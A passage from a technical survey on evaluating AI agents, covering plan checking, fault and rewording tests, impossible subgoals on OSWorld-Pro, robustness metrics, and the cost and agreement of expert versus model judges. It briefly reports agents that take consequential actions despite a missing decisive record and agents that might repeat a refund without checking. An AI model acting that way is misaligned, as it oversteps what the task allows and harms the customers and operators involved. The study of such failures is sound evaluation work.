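Enforcing the unchecked plan raised the success rate by 33 percentage points over no plan, even though more than half of the runs hit an invalid call. One possible reading is that the plans had the right outline and the wrong details, which the agent could repair as it went along. The errors also came early. Only 42% of the runs with an unchecked plan opened with four valid calls, compared with 82% of those with a checked plan. (Runs that finish in fewer than four calls count against both.)

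The recovery rate is misleading by itself. It is much higher with the unchecked plan than with the checked one, but the agent with the checked plan had only 12 runs to recover from, so its true rate could be as high as 24%.

Checking plans in advance did not clearly help in conversations with customers. On the 164 airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench, the GPT-5.4 agent without a plan had the largest share of runs free of invalid calls, at 95%. In a separate comparison on the same tasks, a GPT-5.4 checker that could send a plan back several times changed this share by 0.6 points, with an interval from −1.8 to +3.0. The checker added about 40,700 tokens and three minutes to each run. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that the customer's replies make a plan outdated before the agent has carried it out, though they didn't test this.

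### Comparing runs with and without a plan

Li, Ning and Kong (2026) show in *The Default Trap* how the obvious test of whether a plan matters, removing it, can go wrong. They chose tasks with two useful lookups that the agent could do in either order, such as hotel ratings and hotel prices. They ran each task without a plan and with each of two plans that differed only in which lookup had priority.

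On 96 retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna chose lookup A in 90.9% of runs when the plan put A first, in 84.9% with no plan and in 0.3% when the plan put B first. Swapping the priorities changed how often it chose A by 91 points, so the agent does follow plans. Removing the A-first plan changed the rate by only six points because the agent usually chose A anyway. An evaluator who tested only the removal might conclude that the agent barely used the plan.

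Without a plan, an agent's behavior can also depend on trivial details. In a further test on 20 retail tasks, lookup A was the first order in the customer's account list. Without a plan, Luna opened that order in 96.7% of runs, but it never opened it when the researchers reversed the list. Comparisons of agents with and without a plan should therefore use more than one ordering of the same data.

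To see whether plans improved the final result, Li and colleagues let three models finish 40 tasks, three times under each condition. The tasks came from retail and airline customer service and from AgentDojo, which covers office, travel and banking applications. Here are four of the nine combinations of model and task type:

| Tasks and model | Success with no plan | Success with A-first plan | Success with B-first plan |
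|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.0% | 77.8% | 75.6% |
| Airline, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.8% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 86.1% | 80.6% |

Across all nine combinations, the change in success ranged from −19.4 to +8.3 points. AgentDojo had 12 tasks with three runs of each, so −19.4 points is seven runs out of 36 and +8.3 points is three. No retail or airline difference was clearly distinguishable from zero, but a real gain or loss of five points could easily go unnoticed in samples this small.

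Planning had a clearer effect on token use in one case. On the airline tasks, Gemini used 90,700 tokens per run without a plan and 133,800 or 138,500 with one, an increase of 47.5% or 52.6%. Dividing by the success rates gives about 295,000 tokens per solved task without a plan, and 435,000 or 416,000 with one. This is a large increase for, at best, one more success in 39 runs.

These plans did little more than tell the agent what to read first, and a single sentence stating the same priority steered the agents about as strongly in retail and airline tasks. The results are therefore evidence about hints, so they don't contradict the large gain that Rezaeian and colleagues found from plans for whole tasks.

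### Four ways to disturb a run

A disturbance test starts with several normal runs of every task. The evaluator then changes one thing, repeats the tasks the same number of times, and compares the results task by task. Because only one thing changes at a time, the evaluator can tell which change caused a failure.

Rabanser and colleagues inject a fault into each tool call with 20% probability. Of these faults, 30% are timeouts, 25% are server errors, 20% are rate limits and 15% are failed connections. In the remaining 10%, the tool returns truncated, malformed or empty data. After the software's own retries, only about 2% of calls reach the agent as faults. At that rate, a run of ten calls would have about an 80% chance of containing no visible fault, and only about one call in 500 would return damaged or empty data.

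In the pseudocode, a call that ends in a fault never reaches the tool, so the agent can always safely try again. In a real payment system, a refund may go through before the reply times out, and an agent that repeats the call without checking then pays the customer twice. An evaluator can test for this by letting the refund go through, dropping the tool's reply, and seeing whether the agent looks up the refund before it pays again.

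**This test renames or reorders interface fields.** In the τ-bench version, "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM", and the software wraps the whole reply in an extra layer. The tools' parameter names also change, but the software translates them back before executing a call, so the underlying data stay the same. The GAIA version also edits the question, for example by lowercasing it and adding "please", so it overlaps with the rewording test.

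GPT-4o reworded each task's instruction five times in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For τ-bench, the simulated customer kept this style for the rest of the conversation.

Someone has to check that rewording a task doesn't change what the agent must do, as two of the published examples show. One GAIA-style question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The reworded question is about the population of Paris, which removes most of the reasoning and could hide a weakness in the agent. In a flight booking, "3 checked bags" became "a few bags with me---three total", which an agent could reasonably take to mean hand luggage, so a sound agent could look fragile. This second example comes from a stronger level of rewording than the one behind the main results.

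A subgoal is an intermediate result that a task requires and that can be checked separately. The evaluator can **make a subgoal impossible** by removing a record, permission or menu option it depends on, and then confirm that no other route exists. The agent should stop pursuing the subgoal, report what is missing and finish whatever remains possible. An agent that always gives up would do perfectly on such tasks, so each one needs a matching version in which the subgoal is possible. The evaluator then measures how often the agent completes the possible version and how often it stops correctly on the impossible one, and a good agent has a high rate on both.

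### Most agents cope with the Princeton faults

Princeton University's tracker scores 15 agents on the first three disturbances:

| Disturbance | Average score | Range | Agents scoring at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.97 | 0.81–1.00 | 12 |
| Interface changes | 0.95 | 0.82–1.00 | 9 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.86 | 0.76–0.96 | 2 |

The scores for faults and rewording span about equally wide ranges, but most fault scores are near the top, with a few weak agents below. Eight agents have a perfect score for faults and none has one for rewording, so rewording better separates agents that otherwise look equally robust. Rewording lowered most leading models' scores only slightly on τ-bench but caused pronounced drops for several on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench allows only a narrow set of valid calls, which limits the damage from a misreading. On GAIA, a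 slightly different reading can lead the agent to a completely different web search.

They also acknowledge that the faults and interface changes cover only part of what agents meet in use. For example, the tests don't include a database moving to a new structure or a service replacing its interface. Because the agents saw so few faults, their high fault scores are best read as evidence that they tolerate occasional brief faults.

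### Why the robustness ratio can flatter a weak agent

All three scores use the same ratio:

robustness = min(accuracy under disturbance / normal accuracy, 1)

The score divides accuracy under faults by normal accuracy, so an agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90. This stops a capable agent from looking robust just because it starts high, but it can make a weak agent look robust instead. The weakest agent on the leaderboard has an accuracy of 16.7% and a perfect fault score of 1.00. It fails about five tasks in six even without faults, so faults can cause few additional failures. Another agent has an accuracy of 79.0% and a fault score of 0.95, so it still succeeds on roughly 75% of tasks when faults occur. A buyer who ranked the two by robustness would pick the weaker agent, which succeeds less than a quarter as often.

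The ratio is also noisier for weak agents. On 26 tasks, losing one solved task lowers the ratio to 0.75 for an agent that normally solves four, but only to 0.95 for one that normally solves 20. The cap makes a disturbance with no effect look harmful on average, because chance will push some agents slightly below their normal accuracy and others slightly above it, and the cap removes only the gains.

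It is better to report both accuracies and the uncapped difference, with an interval. Even then, an agent could lose five tasks and gain five others without any change in its accuracy. A per-task measure catches this:

retention = tasks solved in both conditions / tasks solved in the normal condition

An erratic agent will fail some tasks it passed before, even without a disturbance. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task would pass only about 60% of those tasks again in a second normal run. The evaluator should therefore compare the share of tasks passed again under disturbance with the share passed again in a second normal run, and attribute only the difference to the disturbance.

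### What happens when a route stays closed

An agent can get past a timeout by retrying, without a new plan. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests replanning more directly by blocking routes to the answer for the whole run. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent can't see the full list of tools, so on each of up to 100 turns it searches for tools, calls one it has found, or gives its answer. Every task needs at least five different calls, and the agent has to work out the intermediate facts itself. For example, it may have to find an order number before it can find the status of a refund.

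Before a blocked run, the software replaces some of the tools on the routes to the answer with substitutes. Some substitutes return an error message. Others return a wrong value without any warning, such as a refund status of "tuna". The rest perform a related task instead, such as reporting the status of the order rather than the refund. At least one complete route always remains open, and every model faces the same blocked tools.

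Without blocking, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.1% of tasks correct, the most of the ten models, and GPT-5.4 got 51.9%. GPT-5.4 fell to about 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest one. Its robustness ratio in the longest-route condition would be 0.22, whereas no agent in the Princeton fault test scored below 0.81. Agents that recover from a brief outage can evidently still fail badly when they have to find another route.

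Some of that fall comes from task length rather than replanning. Accuracy also tends to drop on longer tasks when no tool is blocked, so an agent would be less accurate on the longest route even if it were told at the start that the others were closed. A fairer comparison would match each blocked task with an unblocked one that needs the same number of calls.

The substitutes that silently returned wrong values did the most damage. Agents tried to use values from unreliable tools in 12.0% of later calls when the failures were silent, compared with 9.7% when the tools returned error messages. A fault test made up mostly of timeouts and server errors therefore leaves out the failures agents handle worst.

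Liu and colleagues also looked at where the unblocked runs went wrong. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent obtained something useful, then made a call that led nowhere and never made progress again. The cause was often a poor choice among the tools the agent had found. For 78% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped. Agents tended to use whatever they had found most recently.

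The researchers conclude that agents rarely recover from a wrong turn, because the agent got back on track in only 3% of failures in the four models they analysed. This is weak support, because the failures exclude agents that got back on track and then succeeded. Measuring the recovery rate requires counting all runs with a wrong turn, as Rezaeian and colleagues do for invalid calls.

### Partial progress on long desktop tasks

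A single pass or fail gives little information about a run with dozens of steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which the agent has to complete in order. In one task, the agent prepares a quarterly review by creating a spreadsheet, adding totals and a chart, writing a report that draws on the figures, and building a presentation that includes the chart. An outcome check on the finished presentation would give zero both to an agent that never opened the spreadsheet program and to one that failed on the last slide.

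Some subgoals turned out to be impossible, for example because a menu lacked the option that the task called for. The researchers kept them in, and a task counts as complete if the agent achieves every subgoal that human annotators considered possible. The table shows seven of the 14 models:

| Model | Tasks completed | Possible subgoals completed | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per possible subgoal not completed | Steps per impossible subgoal |
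|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 6.7 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 91.0% | 8.7 | 18.9 | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% | 5.6 | 10.7 | 26.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 |

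Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost the same share of tasks, but Opus 5 missed more of the subgoals in the tasks it failed. It missed about 59% of them, compared with about 27% for Sol, assuming every task had the same number of possible subgoals. A user willing to finish the job by hand would therefore prefer Sol's failures, because they leave less to do.

Step counts need the same care as call counts, because one step can contain several mouse and keyboard actions. Kimi K3 averaged 42 steps per task but wrote about 126,000 tokens, while Opus 5 took 76 steps and wrote about 23,000. Averages also don't show long detours. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 consecutive steps on actions unrelated to the task.

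An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled which subgoal each step was aimed at and whether the agent completed that subgoal. Wang and colleagues see little sign that the judge favours itself, because it ranked four other models above itself on completed tasks. But the three GPT-5.6 models take the top three places on completed subgoals, so some favouritism remains possible.

The judge is weakest at telling whether a subgoal is possible. In tests, it marked only about a third as many steps impossible as people did. If the step counts rely on these judgments, some sensible decisions to stop will be counted as failures on possible subgoals. Such errors probably can't explain the gap between 9.5 and 39.8 steps, but they could explain a difference of two or three.

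### When an agent should keep trying

On impossible subgoals, Opus 5 stopped after 9.5 steps on average and Sonnet 5 after 39.8. Opus 5 also spent only 10.5 steps on the possible subgoals it failed to complete, so it may stop after about ten steps whatever the cause of the trouble, rather than because it recognizes a dead end. Sonnet 5 kept going longer in both cases and completed more of the possible subgoals (89.2% against 85.6%).

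An agent that recognized dead ends would spend fewer steps on impossible subgoals than on possible ones that it fails. Only two of the 14 models did, Opus 5 and the much weaker Qwen 3.5, and for Opus 5 the difference was a single step. Most models spent more steps on the impossible ones. This weakly suggests that low step counts have more to do with giving up early than with recognizing that a subgoal is impossible, though the two groups of subgoals may differ in other ways. Among the four Claude models, the two that persisted longest on impossible subgoals also completed the largest shares of the possible ones.

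Persistence alone doesn't help much either. Whenever an agent in PlanBench-XL was about to stop with a wrong answer in a blocked run, Liu and colleagues told it to keep exploring, up to five times. Most models gained less than five percentage points. An operator could expect even less, because the agents were told to continue only when their answer was wrong, and in ordinary use nobody knows that at the time.

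Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on its chance of success, the value of success, the cost of the attempt and the harm it might do:

chance of success × value of success > cost of the attempt + expected harm

Suppose finishing a subgoal is worth $5 and an attempt costs 20 cents. A harmless attempt is worth making if its chance of success is above 4%. This favours retrying after a timeout or checking a submenu the agent hasn't opened, but not clicking an unresponsive button for the twentieth time, because each failure makes success less likely. Now suppose the attempt also has a 10% chance of paying a second $49.99 refund. The expected harm is about $5, so the attempt isn't worth making even if it is certain to succeed.

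Persistence is clearly a fault when the agent carries on without something it needs. When Lin and colleagues removed a decisive record, the agents took the consequential action anyway in about half of the runs. Counting steps would not have revealed the problem, because going ahead can take fewer steps than stopping. For every impossible subgoal, the evaluator should record whether the agent ended by reporting the obstacle, running out of steps, or acting as if the obstacle weren't there.

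## What expert grading and model grading cost, and how far they agree

Code can count the steps an agent spends on an impossible subgoal, but telling whether the agent reported the obstacle or ignored it requires reading the run. An expert grade is a trained or professionally qualified person's judgment of a run, and it can take more than a working day when the run is long. A language-model judge can often do the same reading for less than a dollar. Current judges come close to experts at deciding whether an agent completed something, but they do much worse at deciding whether it was possible.

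### How to collect expert grades

The most detailed recent example is OSWorld-Pro, the 305 desktop tasks that Wang and colleagues divided into subgoals.

The first decision is whether to grade whole runs, subgoals or single steps, because this largely determines the cost. Experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' study gave one verdict per run, which took about 11 minutes. Wang and colleagues had people label every step, which took more than 16 hours per task. Their desktop runs were probably longer too, but putting four labels on each of about 55 steps is a lot of work on any run. A verdict on the whole run is enough to measure the success rate, and grading subgoals is enough to measure partial progress. Step labels are worth collecting only if somebody needs to know where the agent lost time or went wrong.

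Next come written guidelines. The OSWorld-Pro annotators answered four questions about each step, always in the same order:

1. Which subgoal was the agent working on?
2. Was that subgoal possible in this environment?
3. Did the step make observable progress on it?
4. Did the step complete it?

If the answer to the second question is no, the last two answers must also be no. The guidelines also settle borderline cases. For example, checking a subgoal that is already finished doesn't count as progress, and creating a substitute for a missing file doesn't usually make the subgoal possible. Before labelling steps, annotators rated how clear and safe the task was, and skipped every task that scored below 5 out of 5.

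Graders also need screening. The 25 annotators and reviewers came from five countries. The annotators had at least a bachelor's degree and six months of experience with this kind of labelling, and they passed tests of English, Linux and the workflow, including two sample tasks with known answers. Tasks that involved coding went to people with a technical background. The organizers banned the use of language models and checked for repetitive answers and suspicious working times.

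Two people should then grade the same runs independently. Wang and colleagues at first asked experienced reviewers only to comment on the annotators' work. The reviewers were good at pointing out particular mistakes but struggled to give full feedback on labels that had taken an annotator 5 to 20 hours. In the final procedure, the reviewer labels the whole run before seeing the annotator's answers, and the software then highlights the differences.

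If expert grades are used to test a model judge, the experts should see the same information as the judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had three experts grade 100 tool-use runs using the judge's instructions, the completion criteria and the list of database changes. If the experts had received more information, it would be unclear whether a disagreement came from poor judgment or missing evidence.

Finally, the graders have to settle their disagreements. In OSWorld-Pro, the annotator had to rework a task if the reviewer disagreed on more than 5% of its steps. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), which tests whether models can plan research, a third annotator settled disagreements. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), three experts debated until they agreed, which added 28.5 hours to the 58 they had spent grading. Debate may produce better final labels, but researchers have to measure agreement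 before the debate, because graders who have discussed a case no longer judge it independently.

### Cohen's kappa

Two graders can agree most of the time simply because one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of items on which the graders agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave the same number of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

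Suppose two experts read 100 refund runs and record whether the agent checked eligibility before it paid:

| | Expert B: checked | Expert B: not checked |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: checked | 84 | 6 |
| Expert A: not checked | 6 | 4 |

The two experts agree on 88 of the 100 runs. Each answered "checked" 90 times, so by chance both would say "checked" on 81% of runs (0.9 × 0.9) and "not checked" on 1%, for a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. The low value reflects a real disagreement about skipped checks, since Expert B confirmed only four of the ten that Expert A found. If each expert had answered "not checked" for half of the runs and they still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76.

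Raw agreement with experts can be high even when a grader can't tell good work from bad. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), experts passed 94 of 435 proofs, so a program that failed every proof without reading it would agree with them 78.4% of the time but have a kappa of 0. Three inexpensive models had kappas between 0.61 and 0.73, and the whole test cost $2.74.

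By a common convention, a kappa above 0.6 counts as substantial agreement and one above 0.8 as almost perfect, but these cutoffs are arbitrary. Kappa tends to fall when one answer becomes rare, even if the graders are just as careful, so kappas from different tasks are only roughly comparable. A report should give the raw agreement and the share of each answer along with kappa.

### How the OSWorld-Pro judges compared with people

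The OSWorld-Pro annotation produced 67,264 labels and took over 5,000 person-hours. Annotators and blind reviewers agreed with a kappa of 0.987 on which subgoal a step was aimed at, 0.940 on completion, 0.869 on progress and 0.847 on whether the subgoal was possible. The annotation rules probably account for some of this agreement. The subgoals have a fixed order, so for most steps an annotator only chooses between the current subgoal and the next one, and two people who both call a subgoal impossible automatically agree on progress and completion.

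Wang and colleagues then gave the same runs to three OpenAI models at several levels of reasoning effort. Each request contained a whole run, including every screenshot. Models from other companies rejected requests of this size, so the comparison covers only OpenAI models.

For the step labels, the study reports macro-F1. The F1 score for an answer combines precision, the share of the judge's uses of that answer that people confirm, with recall, the share of people's uses that the judge finds:

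F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. The subgoal column below instead gives the share of subgoals for which the judge and the human labels agree on whether the agent completed them.

| Grader | Cost of grading all 305 runs | Subgoal completed (agreement) | Subgoal possible (macro-F1) | Step made progress (macro-F1) |
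|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | – | 95.6% | 91.6 | 94.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | $249.60 | 94.1% | 61.9 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | $188.99 | 83.8% | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum reasoning | $155.04 | 93.9% | 62.0 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | $95.36 | 91.5% | 65.2 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum reasoning | $15.45 | 91.2% | 58.9 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | $9.53 | 84.3% | 58.9 | 53.6 |

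When judging whether subgoals were completed, the best model judge's agreement with human labels is 1.5 percentage points below a second human's. Correcting for chance changes the gap only slightly. People marked about 65% of subgoals as completed, so if the judge did too, its kappa would be about 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the second human.

The same judge scores 61.9 against 91.6 on whether a subgoal was possible. Its score is worse than it looks, because a judge that called every step possible would be right on about 85% of steps but still get a macro-F1 of about 46. Wang and colleagues suggest that the question is partly subjective. When an agent can't find a menu option, the option may not exist, or may be in a submenu the agent hasn't opened. But two people with the same guidelines agreed well on these cases, so subjectivity can't be the whole explanation.

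Sol did worse on this question when it reasoned more. It marked 9.7% of steps as impossible with no reasoning and 5.1% with maximum reasoning, while people marked 15.3%. One possible reason is that a model with more time to think finds more ways the agent might still have succeeded.

The cheaper models are nearly as accurate as Sol at judging which subgoals an agent completed. Terra at maximum reasoning scores 0.2 points lower than Sol and costs 38% less. Luna costs a sixteenth as much as Sol and scores 2.9 points lower, or about 80 more wrong verdicts over 2,814 subgoals. The gap is much larger on progress, where Luna scores 52.8 and Sol 74.7. Luna is a reasonable choice for an evaluator who only needs to know which subgoals an agent completed, but not for one who wants to find wasted steps.

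Switching off Sol's reasoning is a poor way to save money, because it cuts the bill by only 24% and lowers agreement on subgoals by more than 10 points. The token counts and totals imply that about $176 of each Sol bill pays for reading the runs, whatever the reasoning level. Switching to a smaller model also reduces the price of reading.

High agreement on subgoals doesn't guarantee high agreement on whole tasks. If errors were independent, with about nine subgoals per task, a judge that is right on 94.1% of subgoals would get every subgoal right in only 57% of tasks, and the second human would in 66%. The real figures are probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the same runs. When the researchers compared the share of subgoals completed in each task, Sol was off by an average of 7 percentage points and the second human by 4.

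### Where a ratio of 400 to 1 comes from

The human labels took 5,000 hours for 305 tasks, or 16.4 hours per task. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, they cost about $328 per task. Sol's labels cost $249.60 in total, or 82 cents per task, so the human labels cost about 400 times as much.

The $20 hourly wage is the weakest part of this calculation. Wang and colleagues publish no pay rates, and 80% of their annotators were in India or Nigeria, so the true rate may have been well below $20. At $5 an hour, the ratio would be 100. *Metric Match* (2026), a study of how to choose cases for testing judges, cites rates of up to $500 an hour for labelling by oncologists, which would raise the ratio to 10,000. The 5,000 hours appear to include the reviewers' labels as well as the annotators'. With only one person per run, the ratio at $20 an hour might be closer to 200.

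The judge's cost is also an estimate. The researchers multiplied token counts by OpenAI's public prices. They applied no discount for cached text, which may make the estimate too high, and used the price for the shortest inputs, which would make it too low for very long runs if those cost more per token. Each judge graded the runs once. In early trials, three repeats differed by at most 0.6% in average macro-F1, so repeated grading would probably change the agreement figures very little.

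The sum also leaves out three other costs:

- **Designing the judge.** The researchers tried tens of variations before they settled on one request per run. Their first design asked about every subgoal at every step, which would take about 500 requests for an average run.
- **Testing it.** Nobody would know that Sol is good at completion and poor at possibility without the human labels.
- **Running the agent.** This cost between 15 cents and $9.56 per task, depending on the model. With Sol as the agent, a run cost almost 12 times as much as grading it. With Luna as the agent, a run cost 51 cents, which is less than Sol charges to grade one.

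The cost of testing a judge matters most when an evaluator grades few runs. The study used its judge on 14 models, which comes to about $3,500 at 82 cents per run. People working at the human labellers' pace for $20 an hour would cost $1.4 million, or 400 times as much. If we add the $100,000 for the human labels to the judge's cost, the ratio falls to about 14. It would be about 105 if 30 labelled runs had been enough to test the judge.

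Other projects have also found that preparing material to test judges takes a lot of time. For *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use agents, three-way labelling of whole runs and the later checks took about 800 hours. Designing and recording 850 long runs for *AgentHorizon* (2026) took 3,400 hours, or four hours each. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, checked its judge on only 12 attempts because expert grading was so slow. Those attempts contained 1,152 verdicts, but verdicts on the same spreadsheet are related, so they are weaker evidence than 1,152 separate cases would be.

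### Why other studies found smaller ratios

Two earlier studies also reported the costs of expert and model grading for the same kind of work. In 2024, Zhuge and colleagues had three experts grade three coding agents on 55 programming tasks with 365 requirements. In *PaperBench* (2025), agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, and a judge checks each attempt against a long list of requirements written with the papers' authors.

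| Study | Human work | Assumed hourly wage | Cost of people | Cost of judge | Ratio | Ratio at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuge and colleagues | 86.5 hours, three experts and a debate | $15 | $1,297.50 | $30.58 | 42 | 283 |
| *PaperBench* | 12 hours for one attempt (assumed) | $100 | $1,200 | $66 | 18 | 18 |
| Wang and colleagues | Over 5,000 hours, annotators and reviewers | $20 | $100,000 | $249.60 | 400 | 2,000 |

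Wages explain only part of the variation, since the ratios still differ by a factor of about 110 if everyone is paid $100 an hour. The number of people also matters. In the study by Zhuge and colleagues, a single expert working without the debate would have needed about 19 hours. At $15 an hour, that would cost $290, only nine or ten times as much as the judge.

How often the judge reads the same material affects cost even more. The *PaperBench* judge answers a separate question for each requirement, about 416 per paper, and receives the paper and relevant files again for each one, which uses about 50 million tokens per attempt. In OSWorld-Pro, the judge reads a run once and answers all the questions together, using about 145,000 input tokens.

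The cost of human grading for *PaperBench* is also uncertain. The assumed 12 hours per paper would allow less than two minutes per requirement, but in early trials the researchers found that expert grading took tens of hours per paper. At 30 hours, human grading would cost 45 times as much as the model judge. *PaperBench* also treats human grading as perfect instead of measuring how well two experts agree, so there is no human score to compare with the judge's F1 of 0.83. Random answers would score 0.49. A stronger model, o1, scored 0.84 but cost $830 per attempt, not far below the assumed cost of human grading.

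Writing the requirements costs money whether experts or models do the grading. Each *PaperBench* list of requirements took tens of hours of work, and TAE-Bench cost about $63 per task for design, annotation and evaluation. Running the agent on one *PaperBench* paper cost about $400, six times as much as grading the result.

Prices have fallen since then. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of agents that write research reports, spent $629 on its judge to grade 2,304 reports, or about 27 cents each. Ten PhD-level annotators labelled the same kind of material, and their agreement was 0.841 (kappa).

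The 2024 study is still useful for its data on how experts err. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of requirements. One expert matched the final consensus on only 76% to 83% of them, depending on the agent, and the other two on 87% to 93%. A majority vote of the three matched it on 94% to 95%, so two careful colleagues can correct most of one person's mistakes. However, all three had helped form the consensus, so their scores look better than they would against an outside standard.

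The study also compared two judges that cost almost the same: a plain language model, and an agent that found and read the relevant files before answering. Without access to the coding agents' logs, the plain judge matched the consensus on 60% to 84% of requirements, and the agentic judge on 84% to 90%. The plain judge's 84% was only six points better than answering "no" every time would have scored, because the agent it was grading met only 22% of the requirements. Judges that gather evidence have since become common enough to have their own survey, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026).

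### Judges mostly agree with experts where experts agree with each other

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on professional work such as legal documents and sales forecasts. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Grading one model took nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or nearly 2,000 hours if each comparison was done separately.

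*GDPval* asks a broad question about which piece of work is better. *MKA* (2026), another test of professional tasks, has narrow criteria, such as whether a computed value is within a stated tolerance. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives partial credit for answers to business cases. The table compares these with the completed subgoals in OSWorld-Pro:

| What graders decided | Two experts agree | Judge and expert agree |
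|---|---|---|
| Whether work meets a factual criterion (*MKA*) | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Whether an agent completed a subgoal (Wang and colleagues) | 95.6% | 94.1% |
| Which of two pieces of work is better (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| Score on a business case, to within 10 points (*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*) | 46.7% | 40.0% |

The judge's agreement falls when the experts' does, and is always a few points lower. A figure such as 66% would therefore be poor for factual criteria, but it isn't far from what a second expert achieves when choosing the better of two reports.

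Some studies divide the judge's agreement by the experts' agreement, which gives 96% for *MKA* and would give 93% for *GDPval*. This ratio makes a judge look better than it is when chance agreement is high. Two graders choosing the better report by coin toss would agree half the time. The *GDPval* experts are about 21 points above that level and the automated grader about 16, so the grader achieves about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. Patwardhan and colleagues thought kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, less suitable because their graders could also declare a tie, but versions of kappa exist for ordered answers like these. They still recommend human experts for grading *GDPval*. Their automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed less well with experts on the work of OpenAI's stronger models.

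A model judge can be unreliable even where experts agree. The OSWorld-Pro annotators agreed well on which subgoals were possible, but even the best judge did badly on that question. An evaluator therefore has to test the judge on each question separately, because a judge that does well on one may not do well on the others.

A judge can also appear to agree with experts better than they agree with each other. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of teams of agents, four experts looked for invented values in long transcripts. The experts' agreement with each other was only 0.398, measured with a kappa for more than two graders, but the judge had a kappa of 0.707 with their majority vote. A majority vote removes many individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than a single expert. A fair comparison would also measure how well each expert agrees with the majority of the other three.

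### Explaining a failure is harder than detecting it

Agreement also drops when graders have to say why a run failed. In Dong and colleagues' audit of failed computer-use runs, the two models had a kappa of 0.71 on whether each failure was genuine and 0.41 on its cause. People also reviewed some of the runs. On whether those failures were genuine, the two human groups had a kappa of 0.59 with each other and between 0.19 and 0.32 with the models. The runs they reviewed included every case on which the models had disagreed, so agreement on ordinary runs should be higher.

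People have similar trouble with causes. For *LocalLSTC* (2026), two PhD-level researchers labelled the control problems in 185 desktop runs, such as an agent caught in a loop. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.79 for loops and 0.47 for the catch-all label "other". They chose exactly the same set of labels for only 63% of runs, though with seven independent labels, about 94% agreement on each would be enough to produce a figure that low.

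*CUARewardBench* (2025) found redundant actions much harder to identify reliably than incorrect ones, and largely left them out. Experts may therefore disagree about which calls were unnecessary. Anyone checking an efficiency measure, such as the effective interaction rate, against expert labels should measure how far the experts agree before attributing a mismatch to the measure.

Smaller questions with written reference notes are much easier for a model to grade. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a model judge decided whether a customer-service or tool-using agent had met individual subgoals, with notes on what to look for. Its kappa with a human grader was between 0.84 and 0.92. The evidence is thin because one of the tests had just 73 subgoals and the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement.

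### Errors that go mostly one way

A judge can rank work sensibly and still give the wrong marks. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models marked student projects out of 100, and the researchers compared the marks with those of teaching assistants:

| Judge | Average difference from teaching assistants | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
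| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 points | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 points | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 points | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 points | 0.46 |

Of the seven models, Opus had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, but its own marks were 41 points lower. Haiku came closest to the assistants' average but was the worst at telling good projects from bad ones. Opus would be the better choice for ranking projects, and Gemini for assigning marks. The assistants may have been generous, so the comparison doesn't show that their marks were right. The models also used slightly different criteria from the assistants and had no report of what happened when the code ran.

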